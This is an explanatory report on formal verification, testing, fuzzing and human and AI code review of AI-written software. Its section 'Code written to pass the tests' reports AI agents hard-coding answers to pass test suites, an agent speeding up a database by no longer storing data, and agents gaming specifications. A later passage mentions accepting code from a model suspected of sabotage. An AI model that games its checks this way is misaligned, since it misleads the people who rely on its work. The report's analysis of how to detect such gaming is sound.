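In April 2026, the researcher kirancodes tested the top half of this table on lean-zip (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers on the program for about 19 hours, executing it about 106 million times.

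It found two bugs, both outside the proofs. lean-zip's theorems cover compression and decompression, but nobody had proved anything about the module that reads a ZIP file's header. That module reads the size of the contents from the header and requests that much memory without checking that the file is really that large. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashes the program.

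The other bug was in the C++ code of Lean's runtime. To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserves `24 + n`, but it calculates the sum with 64-bit integers:

```
n      = 2⁶⁴ − 1
24 + n = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23
```

The Lean 4 runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads data from the file into memory past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by the time kirancodes wrote about it, and a fix was awaiting approval. Binary search had the same kind of bug, an integer overflow, in the line that computes the midpoint.

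No proof in Lean about lean-zip's source could have caught this runtime bug, because all such proofs assume the runtime is correct. An attempt to prove that the whole executable never makes a memory error would have failed, because the executable includes the runtime. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but that is only partly due to the proofs, because Lean, like Java, prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs.

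Verified cryptography has had similar trouble. According to Symbolic Software, a persistent critic of the verification company Cryspen, a bug in the intrinsics of a verified Cryspen library made it produce wrong results. Intrinsics are small functions that let a program use special processor instructions. Cryspen distinguished a bug in that layer from a bug in the library, but users got wrong results either way. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that Cryspen later published a post on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

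### Compilers, operating systems and processors

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler mistranslates the source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for such errors by generating random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the output. If one compiler's version disagreed with the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to eleven development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

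Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made the verified compiler CompCert produce wrong code. All six were in its front end, which prepares programs for the later stages and was outside the scope of the proof. In one case, the program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled code returned false even though the comparison is always true.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction for reserving memory can only hold a number between −32,768 and 32,767, but the model didn't include this limit. CompCert therefore generated an instruction containing −44,432, and the assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected it.

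Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the stages of CompCert that the proof did cover, although they spent about six years of processor time testing it. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in the corresponding stages. CompCert's main developer responded to the study by extending the proof to more of the front end. The study is some of the best evidence that proof works, but it also shows that proof works only on the code and the model it covers. Regehr, one of the researchers, later noted that confidence in CompCert still requires checking its formal definitions of C and of the processor, or testing it against other compilers.

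A proof can also leave out the compiler. For seL4, Klein and colleagues used automatic tools to show that the kernel's machine code matches the verified C code. If the compiler makes a mistake, this comparison normally fails, and the team then corrects or avoids the mistake.

The seL4 proofs depend on a simplified model of the machine. Klein and colleagues say the model omits the processor's caches, the machine's start-up and most details of its devices, among other things. It also omits time, so the proofs don't rule out an attacker learning secrets by timing the kernel. Klein and colleagues point out that testing relies on assumptions too. If the kernel wrote wrong data into the tables that map memory addresses, tests could cover every path through the code and still miss the error.

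People can always add detail to a model of hardware. Paulson (2025) observes in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* that this could continue down to particle physics, which is itself only a model. He recalls the proof of the VIPER microprocessor of the 1980s. Avra Cohn, who worked on the proof, felt she had to publish its limits because others were overselling it. The proof did not reach the lowest level of the design and left out the start-up phase.

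The seL4 team still tests its verified kernel. Klein told Paulson that the tests cover unproved code and configurations, speed, and whether the kernel works with other software. They also check whether the verified functions do what users expect, which tests the specification.

### Where verified distributed systems failed

A distributed system spreads its work over several machines, so it depends heavily on the lower half of the table. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three verified systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

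| Where the bug lay | Bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code for sending and receiving messages | 5 | A repeated message overwrites newer data with older data |
| Unverified code for saving data and recovering it | 3 | The server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A server that has fallen far behind causes another one to crash |
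| Specifications | 2 | The specification doesn't forbid carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success although the prover has crashed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the hardest part to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues specifically looked for bugs in them. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified protocol to the operating system and network. Nine of these made servers crash or hang, which is particularly bad in systems meant to stay available when a machine fails. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long.

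Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about the operating system or network. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, but it may return only part of one. Chapar's algorithms need a network that delivers every message exactly once, but Chapar sent its messages over UDP, which can lose or repeat them. When Verdi couldn't open its backup file, for instance because too many other files were open, it ran as if no backup existed and continued without the data.

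One crash even occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. A function there called itself once for every missing entry, and after about 500,000 entries it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished calls. The proof assumed unlimited memory, much as Bentley's proof of binary search assumed integers of unlimited size.

The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small number to generalise from. But IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer, so extending the proofs to more components seems to help. A machine-code proof could have caught the stack overflow, because it models the stack. It would have caught the half-read request only if its model of the operating system allowed such reads.

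Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the places where proved and unproved code meet. They wrote tools for this, including one that repeats messages and interrupts disk writes, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Outside the computer

McCarthy's 1989 reply to Fetzer uses the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. One possible specification is that the program clears an aircraft only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. A proof can establish this because it concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. Another possible specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots, working aircraft, and the absence of any aircraft that isn't using the system.

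McCarthy compared this to the difference between giving an order and getting somebody to obey it. A mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft would make it possible to prove that the first specification implies the second. Barwise was less hopeful about such theories. He wrote that modelling the computer is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the user, since a model of the user might need to include what she believes about the program, what she wants and how well she can handle a mouse.

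Even a perfect proof of the unpacking program would not stop an employee of the accounting firm from sending a customer's documents to the wrong person.

### Whether verified parts make a verified whole

De Moura expects verified components to eliminate the bugs that now appear where components meet. If each part has a proof against a shared specification, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". For two parts that run one after the other, the rule behind this claim is:

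```
part A:    if W holds before it runs, X holds afterwards
part B:    if Y holds before it runs, Z holds afterwards
A then B:  if W holds before, Z holds afterwards, provided that X implies Y
```

The claim depends on the condition at the end. Suppose part A produces files of up to 2 GB and part B is lean-zip, whose theorem covers data under 1 GB. Both proofs are valid, but together they guarantee nothing about a 1.5 GB file. If both are in the same proof assistant and use the same definitions, the checker won't accept a combined proof until somebody resolves the mismatch. In that setting de Moura is right, and proof has a real advantage over testing, because two components can each pass all their tests and still not work together.

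Most services combine parts from many sources. Galois finds that proofs combine well inside one carefully built framework but rarely across frameworks. Without a common framework, nobody has to prove that what one part guarantees implies what another relies on, and people may just assume it. Chapar's developers made such an assumption about the network.

Some properties that hold for each program alone can fail when the programs run together, even if every interface matches. Suppose two tasks each need 6 milliseconds of processor time and must finish within 10. Each meets its deadline alone, but if they start together on one processor, they need 12 milliseconds in total, so at least one is late. Similarly, two programs that each run safely in 6 GB of memory can fail together on a machine that has 8 GB. A proof about either program alone helps only if it establishes how much of each shared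 resource the program uses and someone adds up the amounts.

Secrecy is harder still. If one service publishes a message scrambled with a random key and another publishes the key, neither output alone reveals anything about the message, but anyone who has both can read it. Secrecy can also be lost between a specification and the code that implements it. If a specification lets a function return any number, a function that returns somebody's password satisfies it. Klein and colleagues therefore warn that transferring secrecy proofs from seL4's specification to its code needs special care.

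The seL4 team isolates components so that it doesn't have to verify all of them. The kernel stops a component from changing another's memory without permission, so a large unverified component can misbehave without damaging a critical one. This holds only if the access settings meet certain conditions, but a theorem prover can check those conditions for each system, so the proof can cover part of the configuration. The isolation doesn't cover timing, so components that share a processor might still leak information to one another through how long operations take.

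### How many failures a proof could have prevented

Fonseca and colleagues also provide the best available data on this. They collected 555 bugs that users and developers reported over one year in four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Only 12, about 2%, were in the protocols, the part researchers had learned to verify. The code that stores data on each machine had 230, and management tools had 160.

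Proofs of the protocols alone could have prevented about 2% of these bugs. Proofs of everything except management tools, client libraries and configuration could have prevented about 60%, assuming somebody had written a correct specification for all of it. Cheap proofs matter most for getting from 2% to 60%, because most of the bugs were in ordinary code that nobody would have paid specialists to verify.

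Preventing bugs is different from preventing outages, because many bugs never cause an outage and many outages have other causes. If half of a service's outages began with bugs in its own code, which is only a guess, proofs would have prevented between 1% and 30% of them. The upper figure is probably too high, because Fonseca and colleagues left out bugs that didn't affect functional correctness, such as those that only slow a system down.

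Security incidents often start outside the code. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes four incidents from a short period that spring. In one, an AI tool with too much access let attackers into the hosting company Vercel. In another, the password manager Bitwarden shipped a backdoor from a component it depended on. In a third, any user of Lovable, a service for building apps with AI, could read any other user's project.

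The fourth was the loss of $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. Attackers took over the only outside service that confirmed its messages and used it to sign a forged one. Runtime Verification reports that every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified. A proof of those components would have been valid but would not have prevented the loss.

The company chose these cases to show that code can do what its programmers wrote and still let attackers in, so they aren't a fair sample. Lovable's case is also a weaker example than the others, because somebody could have specified that users can read only the projects they have access to, and an attempt to prove that property would have failed if the fault lay in the code.

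## Testing and fuzzing compared with proof for AI-written code

A test that logs in as one user and asks for another user's project would probably have exposed Lovable's flaw, and it takes a few minutes to write. Companies already run tests like this, so the value of a proof is what it adds to them.

### What a pass establishes

The main methods differ in how many runs they cover. This function computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer:

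```
abs(x):
    if x < 0:  return −x
    else:      return x
```

The absolute-value function's only bug is that it returns a negative number for one of its 4,294,967,296 inputs. That input is −2³¹, the smallest 32-bit integer. Its absolute value, 2³¹, is one more than the largest 32-bit integer, so in Java the result wraps around to −2³¹.

An example test compares the result for a chosen input with a known answer, such as `abs(−5) = 5`. It finds the bug only if the programmer thinks to try −2³¹.

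Property-based testing checks a rule, here that the result is never negative, on many generated inputs instead of comparing results with known answers. If the tool picks 32-bit integers evenly at random, a million tests have about one chance in 4,300 of including −2³¹. Good tools also deliberately try extreme values, which would expose this bug quickly, but they would do no better than chance if the function failed at an unremarkable number such as 1,734,201,993.

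Most modern fuzzers track which parts of a program each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. This works well for file formats, because a nearly valid file gets much further into the program than random bytes do. It doesn't help with `abs`, because −2³¹ takes the same branch as −5. The fuzzer also wouldn't detect the wrong answer unless somebody had added the rule to the code as an assertion, because a wrong answer doesn't crash the program.

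In bounded checking, a solver examines every run up to some limit, such as 20 passes through each loop. `abs` has no loops, so the solver covers all of its inputs and finds the failure at −2³¹. But the midpoint calculation in binary search overflows only if the array has more than 2³⁰ cells, so checking every array of up to ten cells would miss the bug.

The only limits on a proof are those written in its statement. An attempt to prove that `abs` never returns a negative number will fail at −2³¹, so the programmer must either change the code or add a precondition that excludes this input.

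| Method | What somebody must supply | What a pass covers | What a failure produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Inputs and the right answers | Those inputs | A wrong answer |
| Property-based testing | A rule and a way to generate inputs | The generated inputs | An input that breaks the rule |
| Fuzzing | An entry point | The generated inputs, usually for crashes only | An input that crashes the program |
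| Bounded checking | A rule and a limit | Every run within the limit | An input that breaks the rule, or a solver that runs out of time |
| Proof | A specification and an environment model | Every run the theorem covers | An unfinished proof, with or without a bug behind it |

### What a million passes say about the next input

Suppose a program fails on a share `p` of the inputs that a test generator produces, and the generator draws each input independently. Then:

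```
chance that n inputs all pass = (1 − p)ⁿ

set this to 5%:   (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
take logarithms:  n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
for small p,      ln(1 − p) ≈ −p,  so  p ≈ 3/n
```

After `n` passes in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about `3/n`, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. For a million passes, that limit is about three in a million.

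That is reassuring for many purposes, but `abs` fails far less often than that, so it would normally pass a million tests. A tester would need about 13 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting −2³¹. The 64-bit version has the same bug, and at a million random tests a second, it would take about 1.75 million years to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The bound also applies to the Lean copies of CPython's functions, which Andrews and Zhang had Claude test on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about them. A copy that matches the original on 30,000 independent inputs could still differ on one in 10,000.

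A more serious weakness is that the bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Customers' inputs may resemble the tests, but an attacker searches for an input that makes the program fail. An attacker who finds one can send it every time, which makes the failure rate 100% however many tests the program has passed.

Anthropic and Theorem found a decompressor flaw triggered by a rare input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers favour short inputs because programs process them faster, so a fuzzer could run for years without producing this one, but an attacker could send it as an email attachment. The theorem covered every input under 64 MB, so Claude could not complete a proof while the flaw was there, though a flaw that needed a 70 MB input would not have prevented the proof.

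### Seven planted bugs

The same project compared the two methods directly. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust that runs code written in a subset of Python. According to OpenNET, the project used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that the interpreter matches a formal account of how CPython behaves. The researchers then planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five of them, while the attempt to prove the faulty code correct caught all seven.

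If a bug violates the specification, no valid proof exists, so a sound checker can't accept one. The experiment therefore tested whether the specification was detailed enough to rule out all seven bugs. It was, but seven is a small sample. By the exact version of the formula above, the specification could still allow up to 35% of bugs of this kind.

The researchers also chose the bugs, and other bugs might have been easier for random tests to find. More tests, or tests aimed at unusual Python features, might have caught some of the five. The count of missed bugs leaves out proof attempts that fail on correct code.

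The project also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both the proved interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95% of them and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. The proof couldn't have revealed them, because it compares the interpreter with a written description of Python rather than with CPython.

### Code written to pass the tests

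The `3/n` bound assumes that the tests did not influence the code. A human programmer whose code passes a thousand tests has nearly always tried to solve the general problem, because storing a thousand answers would be more work. An AI agent that edits code until the tests pass can easily store the answers. If it does, the program passes every test, but that is no evidence that it works on any other input.

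Parallel AI agents wrote Anthropic's 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. Leo de Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the compiler contains hard-coded values that satisfy the test suite, and that it will not generalise. The claim that it will not generalise is too strong, since he also reports that it boots Linux and compiles the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, which hard-coded values alone could not do. But if some of the code is there only to pass the tests, the test results overstate how well the compiler works.

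In Lorica's example, an agent sped up a database by making it stop storing the data. One more test, which wrote a record and read it back after a restart, would probably have caught this.

Hidden tests and tests generated after the code is finished help a great deal, because an agent can't store answers to tests it hasn't seen. De Moura accepts that property-based testing would probably have caught the compiler's hard-coded values, but he argues more broadly that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. For example, if a test generator never produces files larger than 1 MB, a program that corrupts only larger files will pass, however many tests are generated.

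He concludes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true of the step from the specification to the code if the checker is sound. But an agent can still game the specification if it is allowed to write it, or satisfy it in a useless way, which is why Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches to the libraries. Proof leaves an agent far fewer ways to cheat, and people can concentrate on those.

### What tests do better

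AI is reducing the work needed to write tests as well as proofs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, works out rules the code should obey and tests them. Anthropic ran the agent on more than 100 popular Python packages. The agent found a bug in a function for drawing random numbers in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Its proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation.

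The bug report was still useful even though the fix was wrong. Keles points out that testing can show that a particular input fails, which a person can confirm by trying it. A proof is a claim about all inputs, and an unnoticed mistake in a definition or model can undermine the whole claim. Keles therefore trusts a bug report more than an announcement that a system is verified.

Tests also don't require a full specification, as Anthropic found when it rewrote its main service, through which customers' programs reach Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test suite includes, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that covers them all. Although Anthropic had published its proofs about 123 libraries only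 a month before, it used the old Python service as the best available definition of correct behavior. Teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two versions.

A test also runs the real system, including parts that nobody has modelled. The fuzzers in kirancodes's experiment therefore found the memory error in Lean's runtime, which was assumed correct in every proof about lean-zip.

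Finally, a failed proof attempt may not reveal whether the code has a bug. Anthropic is publishing specifications for the libraries it could not prove correct, according to EconoTimes. Each may have a bug, or its proof may be too hard for Claude at present. A fuzzer that finds no bugs still produces a list of inputs the code handled correctly.

### Where proof adds most

An attempted proof can expose bugs even if nobody finishes it. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that two of the four methods in Anthropic's study of logic bugs worked best. In one, Claude searched the source code for flaws. In the other, it argued informally that a program was correct, and each place where the argument failed pointed to a possible bug. When Claude tried to show that safe Rust code never accesses invalid memory, it found a five-line program that reads memory after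 releasing it. The bug had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

This slightly weakens the case for finished proofs, since a company can get some of their benefit by finding a bug through an informal argument and confirming it with an ordinary test. But only a finished proof provides assurance that no bug of the stated kind remains, which is most valuable when attackers choose the inputs.

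Developers can attempt a proof before there is any code to test. The developers of the Monad blockchain began proving properties of a new rule for account balances while it was still a design document. They found the first bug within a few weeks, while trying to prove in Rocq that accounts could always pay their fees, according to *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. That proof was about a model of the rule, and they later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

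A proof also makes testing more informative. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and examines proofs attached to small programs before the kernel runs them. Its developers fuzzed it alongside BCF's checker, which does the same job but is not verified, on about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Some inputs made BCF's checker perform an operation that C leaves undefined, and others triggered internal warnings that stop the whole machine under certain settings.

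Because Keel provably accepts only valid steps, the developers could also use it to test BCF's checker. If BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, and the developers reviewed each case by hand. Tolmach and Klaus likewise expect formal models to serve as references for fuzzing and regression tests (tests that catch old bugs when they return), even before anyone completes a proof.

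Proof perhaps has its largest advantage when several things happen at once. Two tasks of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and a tester usually can't control which one occurs. A bug may appear only in one particular order, so the same test can pass many times and then fail. De Moura gives the example of a database that must survive a crash at any point during a write, while other programs are reading from it. Testing tools find many such bugs, but a proof would cover every crash point and every order.

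He also describes Veil, a tool built on Lean that combines bounded checking with proof. If a protocol breaks its specification, Veil produces a run that shows the failure. If the protocol is correct, Veil can prove it for any number of machines. Its developers used it to verify Rabia, a protocol that servers use to agree on the order of requests. In doing so, they found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of Rabia.

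The proofs for the 123 libraries don't yet offer this advantage, because they model each program as a single thread. A company that runs one of these libraries in many threads still has to rely on testing to find concurrency bugs, which are the bugs tests are worst at finding.

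## Whether human code review can keep pace with AI-generated code

In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and at least one other person reads it, comments on it and decides whether to accept it. A reviewer may notice a concurrency bug that no test triggers. AI agents have made changes much faster to write, but people don't read any faster.

Programmers review code to find bugs, but also to improve it, pass on knowledge, keep the team aware of changes and share ownership, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller and colleagues, 2014) found that about three quarters of the changes made during review improved maintainability and the other quarter fixed functional problems. Formal verification could replace some of the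 review that finds functional problems, but it doesn't make code easier to understand or help train new employees.

### How fast people can read code carefully

Code review began as a formal meeting. At IBM, Michael Fagan had small teams go through programs together at about 150 statements an hour, after each member had prepared alone at a similar pace. His paper *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976) reported that inspections of the design and code found 82% of the known errors in one program.

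Modern reviewers mostly read alone. Jason Cohen, whose company sold review software, analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco for *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually reported fewer defects per line than average. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share the reviewers missed. Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. A reasonable estimate of careful reading speed is 200 to 400 lines an hour.

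Review can miss serious bugs for a long time. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

### How much more there is to read

The share of code written by AI has risen quickly at large companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google had reached 50% by autumn 2025 and reported 75% in 2026, and that its engineers review that code. Microsoft's chief executive put its share at 20–30% in 2025 (MobileSyrup, 2026). Claude writes about 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's code base (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*).

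These shares are a poor measure of the burden on reviewers. If AI wrote 90% of the code but the total stayed the same, reviewers would have no more to read. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share AI writes depends on whether people count code such as single-use scripts, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in speed.

The total amount of code has grown. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by 20%. The average pull request may therefore have become about five times as long, although some of the extra lines may never have been submitted in a pull request.

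The increase is smaller for whole companies, where not everybody uses the tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the fact that firms adopted AI at different times to estimate its effects. Their November update covers 655 firms, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the results. After firms adopted agents:

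| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% |

Review labour rose about as much as lines of code, so these firms seem to have spent as much time reviewing each line as before. They had the time because their programmers spent less of it writing code. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

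Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were approving AI code without really reading it, and he withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He still has reservations about the study. Its data come from firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering work, and those firms are probably more disciplined than most. The study also counts bug reports but not outages.

Reviewers' own accounts are less reassuring. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI, 47% said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said it was less common. More also reported that authors couldn't explain their own changes. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but, as the team noticed only after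 accepting it, would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail.

### Changes that nobody else reads

Early studies found that public projects accepted much AI-written code without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the accepted changes people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub had no review.

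Human review of agent-written code seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of accepted agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 the share was about 14%, the same as for changes written by people.

However, the developer who ran the agent was the only person who examined 40.1% of the agents' changes, compared with 21.5% for human changes. Agents' code gets less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

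Open-source maintainers have a harder problem because they can't limit how much code strangers send them. The founder of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its six-year-old bug reward programme because he couldn't handle the volume of poor AI submissions, according to *AI编程工具催生“代码大爆炸”* on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026). Some projects have banned AI-written contributions. This saves maintainers time, but it also turns away useful fixes, and maintainers can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a change.

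### The arithmetic for one team

Suppose a team's ten developers each used to write 100 lines of code a day. The team produced 5,000 lines a week, which one person could read carefully in 12.5 to 25 hours. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the median developer spent 6–10 hours a week on review. At 8 hours each, the team has 80 hours a week for review.

| Output | Lines per week | Hours to read them all |
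|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 5,000 | 12.5–25 |
| 44% more, as in the 655 firms | 7,200 | 18–36 |
| 8 times as much | 40,000 | 100–200 |

The last row matches Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The example team runs out of review time when its output reaches 3.2 to 6.4 times the old level. The starting figure of 100 lines a day is invented, and a team that wants two reviewers per change would reach the limit at half that output. But the pattern explains why the average firm could keep up while the heaviest users of AI could not.

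One financial technology company already produces code faster than it can review it. 虎嗅网 reports that the company's monthly output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines and that more than a million lines were soon waiting for review. Reading that backlog carefully would take one person 2,500 to 5,000 hours, or between one and three years of work, and each month's new code adds another quarter of that.

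Hiring is of limited help because a new employee needs time to learn the code. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Companies also have a strong incentive to review less. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model predicts software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding.

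### AI reviewers

The obvious way to speed up review is to let AI do it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool in which several agents look for bugs in each change and check one another's findings. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. At the salary assumed earlier, a careful human review of a 1,000-line change costs $250–500.

Anthropic's code review tool finds problems that people overlook. Anthropic says that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. However, Anthropic sells the tool, and its figures don't include the problems the tool missed.

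Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them (HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*). Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the rest would have got past both. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of developers said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

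AI review also hasn't removed the backlog. Of the surveyed developers, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster, but those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that when GitHub's AI reviewer had examined a change, projects accepted human-written changes slightly faster but bot-written changes more slowly and less often.

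A deeper worry is that the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of bugs will together miss only 16% if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if they always miss the same bugs. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations had AI agents review code that the same agents had written. A company that sells AI review paid for the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

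Nobody seems to have measured how far the errors of AI coders and AI reviewers overlap in ordinary code. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that several agents or passes would sometimes catch the same issues. In the closest measurement, GPT-5.3 Codex approved about a quarter of the faulty specifications it had written. A model from a different developer might do better, but models learn from much of the same public code, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

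A proof checker doesn't have this problem. Whatever blind spots the author and the prover share have to show up in the specification.

### Reading only the risky changes

If the team in the example read only the riskiest tenth of its 40,000 weekly lines, it would need 10 to 20 hours, which it has. In the survey, 36% of reviewers said they already judged a change's risk before deciding how much attention to give it.

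Reviewers have difficulty knowing which changes are risky. They used to rely partly on who had written a change, and read a careful colleague's work less closely. One interviewee said that every change now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author has read. The size of a change is no better a guide, since the one-line change would have broken the login.

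Proofs could make this selection safer. If a change leaves the specification alone and the new proof passes, reviewers don't have to look for violations of the proved properties, however large the change is. They could then concentrate on changes to the specification and on code that no proof covers, which might be very little of a compression library but would still be most of what matters in a booking site proved only not to crash.

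### Reading the specification instead of the code

De Moura expects engineers to spend more of their time on specifications as AI takes over the code. The Signal proofs by AlphaProof Code show how much reading this could involve. Their specifications and processor model come to about 26,000 lines, which people have to trust:

```
26,000 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour =  65 hours
26,000 lines ÷ 200 lines an hour = 130 hours
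```

That is two to three weeks of full-time reading, or two to four months at eight hours a week. Reading the 6.5 million lines of proof at the same speed would take 8 to 16 years of full-time work, so the approach is possible only because the checker verifies the proof instead.

Two or three weeks is a short time to spend on software that so many people use. After that, a reader of the Signal specification only has to reread the parts that change, whereas the team in the example has 100 to 200 hours of new code to read every week. A team whose specification changes with every feature benefits much less from this.

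The estimate is probably too low, because it is based on a review speed for ordinary code, 200 to 400 lines an hour. A single wrong symbol in a definition can make a theorem worthless, so a reviewer has to think about each definition and might manage only 50 lines an hour. At that speed, the review would take 520 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

Few people could do this review alone. It requires knowing Lean well, knowing ARM's instructions in detail to judge the processor model, and having a cryptographer's knowledge of what attackers can do to judge the secrecy theorems. Three specialists could divide the work, but one of them would still have to check that the parts fit together, for example that the attacker assumed in the secrecy theorems can observe everything a real attacker could see according to the processor model.

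De Moura, like Kleppmann, suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language. This would help a cryptographer who doesn't know Lean. But if the AI that wrote a faulty definition also explains it, the explanation may describe the intended definition instead of the faulty one. A safer method is for the reader to predict what the specification allows in particular cases, then use a tool to check those predictions.

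Even an expert who has read every line of a specification may know nothing about the code. This makes it harder to find out why a program is slow or runs out of memory, problems the specification may not mention. It also makes it harder to take responsibility for the code. The Linux distribution Debian requires a person to review every change, while the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, as Newman and colleagues report. Under Debian's rule, a passing proof would not be enough to accept a change, because someone has to take responsibility for what the proof doesn't cover.

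## Trusting the specification and the proof checker instead of the author

A checked proof is valid whoever wrote it, so for the properties it covers, a company can accept code even from an AI model that it suspects of sabotage. Instead of the author, the company has to trust everything the proof rests on:

| What to trust | What happens if it is faulty | What can reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
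| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Other checkers, or a proof about the checker |
| Axioms | An axiom such as 2 + 2 = 5 makes every statement provable | A list of the axioms the proof uses |
| Definitions | The theorem describes something else under a familiar name | People who read them, and test cases |
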